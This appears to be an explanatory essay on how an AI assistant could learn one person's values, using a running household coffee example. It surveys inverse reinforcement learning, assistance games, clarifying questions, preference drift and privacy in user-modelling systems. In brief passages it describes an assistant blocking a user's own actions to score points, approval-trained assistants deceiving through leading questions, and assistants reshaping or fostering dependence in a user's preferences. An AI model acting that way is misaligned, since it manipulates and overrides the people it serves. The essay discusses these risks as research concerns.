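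These worlds were tiny, and the robot started with a complete model of what its actions would do. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to work backwards from a snapshot of a simulated body. From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method trained it to balance fairly well. It did less well at running forwards, scoring about a third as much as a policy trained on the true reward, while rewarding the cheetah for resembling the snapshot scored about half as much.

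Later work is closer to real kitchens but has a narrower aim. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) has a robot decide where to put new objects based on how a home is currently arranged and on earlier observations of its owner arranging things. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) explains such arrangements by practical use of space, habitual convenience, which things belong together, and common sense. Ana might keep her jug by the kettle for any of these reasons without caring much where it goes.

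The state of a kitchen can also mislead an assistant about what the owner wants. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy only because he is too busy to clean it. Ana may likewise have been too busy to fix her grinder. Several people may also have shaped the room, though the method assumes only one did. The jug, for example, may have survived because Ana's partner moves it every night.

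The method could be badly wrong about privacy. Ana hasn't covered the camera's lens, though it would take only a second, and the method could treat this as evidence that she doesn't mind the camera. But she may not realise how much it records, or may think she isn't allowed to cover it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses preferences for things no human action brought about, such as oxygen in the air.

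### Working out values from other values

De Font-Reaulx proposes that the assistant infer unseen values from known ones. He doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because it would endanger his health. The same calculation attributed 12 of the 20 minutes in Ana's cup to alertness.

The assistant can try to value the child's sleep in the same way. Suppose it considers bringing Ana coffee in bed. This would save her 7 minutes if she values only the coffee and not making it, but the assistant would have to pass the child's door, with a one-in-two chance of waking the child. The assistant knows that being alert is worth 40 minutes to Ana, and it expects that a child who is up too early would cut her chance of being alert from 0.8 to 0.5. It therefore values the child's sleep at 40 × 0.3 = 12 minutes. The expected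 loss is 6 minutes, which is less than the 7 saved, so it decides to take her the coffee.

But Ana also wants her child to sleep for the child's own sake. If that is worth another 48 minutes to her, the expected loss is 30 minutes and the trip is a serious mistake. The assistant valued the child's sleep only as a means to Ana's alertness, which was already on its list, and it could not have calculated the other 48 minutes from that.

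The method needs a good list of basic values to start from, and de Font-Reaulx takes his from what people generally want. The method can still work for some unusual people. A man who breeds scorpions might keep one by his bed in a locked tank, where it doesn't endanger his health, and an assistant that knew about the tank and the hobby could work out that he wants it there. The method would work much less well for someone whose basic values are themselves unusual.

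De Font-Reaulx thinks the method also covers unprecedented events, since a new kind of catastrophe would still destroy things that people value. This is persuasive for catastrophes because they are bad in almost every way, but it helps less with something new that is good in one way and bad in another. Suppose the assistant could detect early signs of illness in how Ana's hand shakes when she lifts the kettle. Looking for them could benefit her health but intrude on her privacy. The assistant can't predict whether she would be grateful or appalled without information about how much each matters to her.

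### What people in general care about

Other people are an obvious source for the starting list. De Font-Reaulx notes that Spotify can use data on other listeners to predict whether someone will like a band she has never heard. He doubts that this would work for values that depend on a person's particular circumstances, and there is no data to use where nothing similar has ever happened. Language models learn from a huge range of human writing, so they now supply general knowledge about people on far more subjects than music.

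Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, tested how much such knowledge helps with housework. They built simulated homes and a set of 290 preferences, such as storing perishables in the fridge or cleaning surfaces before putting things on them. A model received a vague instruction and had to name the preference that applied, either from the instruction alone or after three demonstrations of the person's behaviour.

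| Model and what it received | Kind of preference | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, exact written descriptions | Where things go and how to handle them | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5, exact written descriptions | Order of tasks | 19% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Where things go and how to handle them | 32% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Order of tasks | 14% | 52% |

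The results without demonstrations are the relevant ones for values that Ana's routine never shows. General knowledge helped models predict where things belong, at least with a perfect description of the scene, but was a poor guide to the order in which someone likes to do things. Ana's assistant has a camera, so its position is closer to Gemini's. The researchers defined the preferences themselves, so the 82 per cent is not an estimate of how many real households a model would guess correctly.

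Results for real individuals are less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions, on topics from personality to economic preferences, and had it answer new questions as that person would. They did this for 1,784 people in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring by algorithm. Their measure of accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale, so even random answers score fairly well. The correlation between the model's answers and people's own answers measures how well the model distinguished one person from another.

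| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model was almost as accurate with no information about a person as with 500 of that person's answers. The answers helped it rank people, but the correlation was weak, at 0.20. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were no better overall.

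The model was also less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, its answers varied less than people's did, so it tended to make unusual people look more ordinary than they are. It rated online targeting as less intrusive than the people themselves did. Although that result concerns advertising, an assistant that consulted a language model about Ana's privacy might well underestimate how much she minds a camera in her kitchen.

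Averages can hide how badly this affects one household. Suppose nine parents in ten want a quiet house until their child wakes, but Ana relies on the noise of the grinder to get her child up for school. An assistant that follows the majority's preference is right in 90 per cent of homes, but it makes Ana's child late every morning.

Peng and colleagues also found signs that the model depends on precedent. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The model reproduced this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because its training text included descriptions of the classic experiment.

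More evidence about a person doesn't necessarily help a language model. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that showing models 20 of a person's own moral decisions produced little or no systematic improvement in predicting the rest. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when people could also be undecided. The decisions therefore contained useful information that the language models didn't use well. But the small network can predict only decisions of the same kind, not the person's views on an unrelated subject such as cats.

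### The norms of an assistant's role

On her first morning in Ana's kitchen, a human helper would keep boiling water away from the cat, even before she had seen Ana do anything. She wouldn't need to estimate how much Ana values the cat, because being careful with other people's pets is part of the job.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help settle them. By their account, a general-purpose assistant should aim to do what a good assistant would do, which is not always what would best satisfy its user's preferences. They think some existing training already works this way, since people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally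 would want it.

A norm against waking sleeping children would keep the assistant out of the hall without needing a value for *w*. If Ana wouldn't have minded, she has lost 7 minutes because of the norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume that preferences carry over from one situation to another, and admits when it can't even estimate the odds that they do. By that standard, the assistant can't treat Ana's making coffee in front of a camera as permission to put another one in the bathroom. This standard handles privacy better than relying on either the uncovered lens or the language model.

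Norms are less useful when they conflict. Suppose Ana has asked the assistant to wake her at six, and the child has crept into her bed. The assistant should both keep its word and let the child sleep, but neither norm determines how long it may delay waking her. A norm of quiet also wouldn't help the mother who uses her grinder as an alarm clock. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, so the norms don't remove the value generalization problem, though they may limit the damage before the assistant has learned those preferences.

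They also leave society to decide the content of the norms. This matters most to people with unusual values, who could end up with standards that suit everybody else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that the people a decision affects most should sometimes have more say than the majority. That could protect a group with shared concerns, but it would do little for a single household with an odd routine.

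Situations without precedent are also hard to handle with norms, because nobody has yet agreed what a good assistant would do in them. If the assistant notices that Ana's hand has begun to shake, concern for her health is a reason to tell her, and respect for her privacy is a reason to say nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have it respect her autonomy and leave a hard choice to her. But it can't ask Ana whether she wants to know about the tremor without hinting that something is wrong.

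## What asking, teaching and testing add to watching

The assistant could ask Ana about coffee without giving away bad news, as a question about a tremor would. So far it has only watched, and Ana hasn't tried to show it anything. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is an inefficient way to teach it to get coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, and tell it what to do about a pot that has sat on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the puffy steam symbol is for and, even if the first cups were undrinkable, try making coffee with her help.

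Standard IRL doesn't model asking, teaching or testing, because it treats the person as acting alone. The 2016 paper replaced it with a game in which both the person and the robot can act to help the robot learn what it doesn't know.

### The game step by step

The paper calls this game cooperative IRL. With θ again standing for what the human cares about, it runs as follows.

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ. The human sees both, and the robot sees only the state. Both know in advance how likely each value of θ was.
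2. Each player looks at the current state and chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on both actions, and the players return to step 2.

The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Because the human and the robot share the payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, and nobody has to program teaching or learning as a goal.

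Games in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve, since each player may need to keep track of everything that has happened. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this game is easier to solve. The only private information is θ, so the game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. Ana's kitchen has two kinds of morning, so if the only open question is whether she values just the cup (reading A) or also the making of it (reading B), there are four hidden states.

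The robot therefore needs to remember only its belief about θ, because some best pair of policies depends only on that belief and the current state. Ana's assistant could delete its record of 72 mornings and keep one number, *p*, the probability that reading A is true. The proof assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the game starts, which Ana and her assistant have never done.

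According to the paper, once the robot can learn nothing more, it should act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. At even odds between A and B, bringing Ana a cup on an ordinary morning gains her an average of 1 minute, so an assistant that could learn nothing more would bring it.

### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show why the most efficient action can differ from the one that teaches best. A human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

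Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, so she would have lost 0.02 on her own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) = 51, the same as the mixed choices.

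Ana could teach in the same way. Suppose reading B is true, so making the coffee is worth 12 minutes to her and the cup 8. One ordinary morning she makes coffee and leaves it on the counter. She ends up with 12 − 7 = 5 minutes instead of her usual 13, a loss of 8. On reading A, the same act would leave her 7 minutes worse off than doing nothing. Even an assistant that assumed she was acting only for herself would find her behaviour about 20 times as likely on reading B as on reading A. If the assistant would otherwise have brought her coffee every day, leaving her 5 minutes worse off each time, she makes up the loss on the second morning.

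The researchers tested instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run. The robot inferred the rewards from her route, then started again from a random square and steered itself. In one condition the human acted as an expert, going straight to the square with the highest reward and staying there. In the other she chose a route that balanced her own reward against how well it would show the robot her preferences, so she might visit two good areas instead of one.

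They ran both conditions on 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, with either 3 or 10 features for the robot to learn about. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot missed by acting on its estimate instead of the true rewards. They also compared the inferred rewards and the resulting routes with the true ones. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for each). These F values mean the difference between the conditions was very large compared with the leftover variation, but they don't give the size of the benefit.

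A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, which corresponds to Ana's *b*. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstration, and one that assumed perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between the many rewards that made the same route optimal.

No people took part, and the simulated teacher had an exact model of how its pupil learned. Ana doesn't know exactly how her assistant learns, so she might leave a cup on the counter to teach it something and it might infer that she no longer likes coffee.

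### When the robot expects to be taught

A demonstration works better if the learner recognises it as one. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a kitchen where a cook had one of four recipes in mind and a robot helped her without being told which. In one version, the cook worked as though the robot learned nothing from her, and the robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In the other, she chose actions partly for what they would tell the robot, and the robot took this into account when interpreting them. The table shows how often they made the right dish in each version.

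| How reliably the cook chooses well | Standard IRL | Teaching cook, robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Coefficient of 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Coefficient of 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The coefficient has the same role as *b* but isn't in Ana's units. Fisac and colleagues emphasise the third row, where mutual understanding doubles the success rate. The first row is less encouraging, because a cook who often chooses badly is also a poor teacher.

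The method also needs a shared convention. If the cook can press a blue or a red button, blue could mean "fetch the blue object", but the reverse code would work equally well if both sides used it. People usually choose the obvious code, but the researchers leave open how a robot should choose one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which this kind of reasoning determines the goal in a single step, while standard inference from behaviour reaches a limit. They tested it on a simple block-building task.

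An assistant that assumes it is being taught can misread someone who isn't teaching. Ana has never signalled that she enjoys making coffee. If she had been trying to teach, her silence would be evidence for reading A, since a teacher on reading B would have found some way to show her enjoyment. But she was only making breakfast, so her silence is very weak evidence for reading A.

### Larger games

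Until recently, researchers had solved these games, now usually called assistance games, only when there were a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change and loses 1 for each wrong one.

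A standard learning algorithm failed because most of the assistant's early guesses about where blocks should go were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method learns separately to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead through possible moves. With a simulated partner, the resulting assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the partner's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 per cent and saved the partner about 4 actions.

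Sixteen people then built houses with different helpers and rated how useful each one was from 1 to 5. The imitation-trained assistant averaged 1.7, the new one 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. Participants liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The choice of simulated partner mattered a good deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players, and those that only pursued the highest reward predicted people's actions poorly. One of these, which approximated noisy rationality, had finished 96 per cent of the house after five minutes, while real players had finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with such partners also did worst overall. The best partners combined planning with imitation of five real people. These results are a reason for caution about Ana's assistant,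 which has used the noisy-rational model throughout, though deciding whether to make coffee is much simpler than building a house.

The Minecraft score also counts a block the same whoever places it, so it can't represent a player who enjoys building. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that it might learn to stop the player from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. An assistant scored on the cups it served would have a similar reason to get to the kettle before Ana.

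*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who must learn to understand each other over many rounds. It gives efficient methods whose total reward approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint policy would have achieved. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption about computation is false.

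### When a question is worth a minute

Ana could spare herself the cold cup on the counter by telling the assistant what she likes, and the assistant could ask. Suppose a question takes up 1 minute of her time, she answers truthfully, and she drinks whatever the assistant brings. On an ordinary morning, being served gains her 7 minutes on reading A and loses her 5 on reading B. The assistant has three options:

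- serving her gains 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 5
- leaving her alone gains 0
- asking first, and serving her only if reading A is true, gains 7*p* − 1

Asking beats leaving her alone when *p* is above 1/7, and beats serving when *p* is below 0.8.

| Probability of reading A | Serve | Leave alone | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.3 |

The answer is worth at most 2.9 minutes in one morning, when *p* is 5/12 and serving and leaving her alone are equally good. A longer conversation would take more time than the answer is worth that morning. But the assistant can use the answer again. If it holds for the next 60 ordinary mornings, a one-minute conversation is worthwhile unless the assistant is already more than 99 per cent sure of either reading.

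In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built the same comparison into assistants based on language models. Their system lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected result, minus the time the user spends reading and replying, is better than that of acting straight away.

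Other systems often choose the question that most reduces uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that the answer may not affect the task. Ana's assistant might have no idea whether she prefers Kenyan or Colombian beans, but if there is only one bag in the house, her answer won't change tomorrow's coffee.

In a test of household planning, the system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model trained specially to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The system also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a version that always asked, so more questions didn't mean better service. General-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. Language models played the users in these tests, though, and simulated users don't lose patience with questions as real people might.

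### A cup she can refuse

So far Ana has had to drink what the assistant brings. If she can refuse it and make her own, serving the cup becomes a way of asking. Suppose refusing takes her a minute and she always takes the better option. On reading A she drinks it and gains 7 minutes, and on reading B she refuses and loses 1. The offer is then worth 7*p* − (1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 1, which is *p* minutes better than asking, because she spends the extra minute only if the assistant has guessed wrong. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, the system also often calculated that asking was no better than acting and accepting the correction.

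Offering Ana the cup also tests which reading is right. With *b* at 0.26, she would refuse it about 74 per cent of the time under reading B and 11 per cent under reading A. A refusal therefore shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 6.6, while drinking it shifts them towards A by a factor of 3.4. The assistant would learn more about serving her from two or three offers than from the 72-morning record.

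Trials can also take up Ana's time and mislead the assistant. She may drink the coffee out of politeness, in which case she loses 5 minutes and the assistant draws the wrong conclusion. She could also make coffee out of habit when she already has a full cup, which would make her look like someone who loves making it. Offers are suitable when a mistake would be small and easy to undo. Nobody should, for example, run a trial with boiling water to find out how she feels about the cat.

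### Answers that mislead

If Ana's answers are right only 80 per cent of the time, whichever reading is true, asking gains 6.6*p* − 2. Asking is then the best of the three original options only when *p* is between about 0.30 and 0.56, a much narrower range than before. If she is right less than about two-thirds of the time, the benefit on a single morning is never worth the minute that asking takes.

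Her mistakes probably won't be random. The students overrated tiredness as a cause of their coffee drinking, which suggests that Ana would answer "I need it to wake up" whether or not that was her main reason. If so, her answer wouldn't be evidence that tiredness is the main reason. The assistant would do better to ask what she wants it to do, since she can answer that without explaining her motives. It could ask, "Shall I bring you coffee tomorrow, or would you rather make it?"

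When the assistant asks Ana in the evening what she will want to drink, she still has to predict how she will feel in the morning. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, criticises the usual practice of asking people to imagine a situation and choose what they would prefer in it, because the answers can be burdensome to collect and may not match what people prefer when the situation arises. If Ana planned on tea every evening but wanted coffee every morning, her sincere answer would depend on when the assistant asked.

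The assistant can also influence the answer by how it words the question. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on human approval can reward deception, because people sometimes approve of unhelpful things. An assistant trained that way might ask, "You'd like me to save you the trouble, wouldn't you?" In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing from a misleading yes, because its reward depends on what the person cares about, not on what she says. This protection assumes that the designers have described her values well enough to train on, and that the assistant can't change those values.

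### When helping changes the preference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, so Ana's tastes are fixed at the start of their game and the assistant can only discover them. A real assistant might change her tastes by helping her.

Suppose reading B is true, but the assistant serves her coffee every morning and she is too polite to refuse. After three months she has lost her skill at making coffee, and her pleasure in making it has fallen from 12 minutes to 4. Making her own cup is now worth 8 + 4 − 7 = 5 minutes to her, and a served one is worth 8. By her new tastes the assistant gains her 3 minutes a morning, but by her old ones it still loses her 5. An assistant that treats θ as fixed can't detect this change, and would take her growing contentment as evidence that reading A had been true all along.

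The arithmetic doesn't settle whether the old tastes or the new ones should count. An assistant that goes by the new ones can justify almost any interference that people get used to, but one that goes by the old ones forever may refuse to help someone who has really come to like being served. Asking her before the change would at least let her decide whether to risk losing something she enjoys.

The same problem could arise with caffeine. If the assistant serves Ana coffee on the mornings when she would have skipped it, she drinks it every day and may come to depend on it more. Each cup would then be worth more to her, so an assistant that measured its success by the worth of the cups it served would seem to keep improving.

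Helping also removes evidence. When Ana made her own coffee, the assistant could see that she would give up 20 minutes for it about half the time. Drinking a cup already in front of her takes almost no effort, so it shows only that the coffee is worth at least a little to her. The assistant could still collect some evidence by not helping on one ordinary morning in ten. On reading A, this would leave her worse off by an average of 0.7 minutes a morning, and the help on the other nine mornings could still affect what she did on the tenth.

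Newman also notes that working with a robot can change people's preferences, and answers collected in advance will miss those changes. The thesis proposes that robots keep learning from people's natural behaviour during the task. This would help an assistant notice that Ana had changed, but it wouldn't show whether she would have wanted to change.

### Systems that already learn from daily activity

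In 2026 several research groups are building machines that do roughly what Ana's assistant does. A prompt in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a language model two days of a person's movements around the house. At 8:20 a coffee filter and a mug go from the cupboard to the coffee maker, and ground coffee goes to the counter. Ten minutes later the mug is on the table. The model must predict which objects the person will need next so a robot can put them out in advance. The log records times and places but doesn't show how much any of it matters to the person.

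*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) starts from the fact that people in similar-looking kitchens can need different help. Its robot keeps a memory of one user's habits, updates it over a five-day scenario, and can take in the user's feedback without retraining.

Researchers have gone further with computers, where recording is easier. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) was partly inspired by computer scientist Mark Weiser's old vision of an alarm clock that detects when its owner is about to wake and offers her coffee. The program it describes reads a person's screen, notifications or email and writes statements about her, each with a confidence score. An assistant called Gumbo uses these statements to suggest actions and carry some of them out.

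In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a month of phone use to predict what each person would do next. The table compares the tests.

| What the system recorded | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 emails each | 18 people | They judged 76% of the statements about them true |
| Screens for 5 days | 5 people | They judged 79% of the statements true |
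| Phone use for a month, about 360,000 actions | 20 people | 17% of predictions matched what the person did next reasonably well, or 26% of the most confident ones |

The last figure is lower partly because the task is harder. The phone model had to predict a sequence of actions out of thousands of possibilities. Another language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity to what happened, with 0.5 counting as a match. The phone model beat the best prompting-based alternative by 39 per cent. Even a perfect score, though, would only show that the model predicts behaviour well. In the paper's example, someone snoozes an alarm three times and the model predicts a fourth. That prediction could be right even if she wouldn't want an assistant to snooze the alarm for her.

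A statement that a person is "happy as a PhD student" comes closer to a value than a predicted tap on a screen. But participants judged these statements themselves, so the 76 and 79 per cent include any mistakes people make about themselves, and some statements were as easy as naming someone's employer. The confidence scores were less useful than the researchers suggest. The program's Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and truth, where 0 is perfect) was 0.17 on email and 0.28 on screens. The screen result is worse than giving every statement a 50 per cent chance, which would score 0.25. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much for an assistant that acts unasked.

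Gumbo decides whether to interrupt with a rule much like the one for serving coffee. It weighs the chance that a suggestion is useful, times its benefit, against the chance that it isn't, times the annoyance. With Ana's figures, and no penalty for staying silent, it would bring her a cup whenever *p* was above 5/12. Gumbo differs in using a language model to estimate the benefits and penalties. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, but it also offered help with things they had already finished.

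The program gave one participant a few ideas for a honeymoon instead of a finished itinerary, because it had recorded that the participant enjoyed planning trips. Ana would want similar help under reading B. But screens and emails contain people's own words, and Ana's kitchen camera captures nothing comparable.

### Consent and privacy

The five people in the screen study were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances. One told them, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Shaikh and colleagues used open models on servers they controlled, and recommended that people run such programs on their own machines. The later phone study also released its recording tools so people could run them privately.

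Before using an observation, the program also checks what kind of information it is, who would receive it, and whether the person would expect it to be shared, based on what she has shared before. In the email study, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One participant was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Another found that the program had taken a phishing email as a sign of personal interests. In the screen study, the program saved sensitive inferences about one participant because they had discussed the subject with other people. The participant thought the standard for a machine should be stricter.

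Shaikh and colleagues also warn that others could use such detailed models to target people through persuasion, advertising or surveillance, and that third parties might build them from people's app activity without consent. Their participants found it hard to stay on guard even with a program they had agreed to. Two of the five sometimes forgot it was running, and two wanted to keep it after the study. Ana could likewise agree to a camera on Monday and stop noticing it by Thursday. Her partner and child would also be in the pictures, and the friends named in those emails had not consented.
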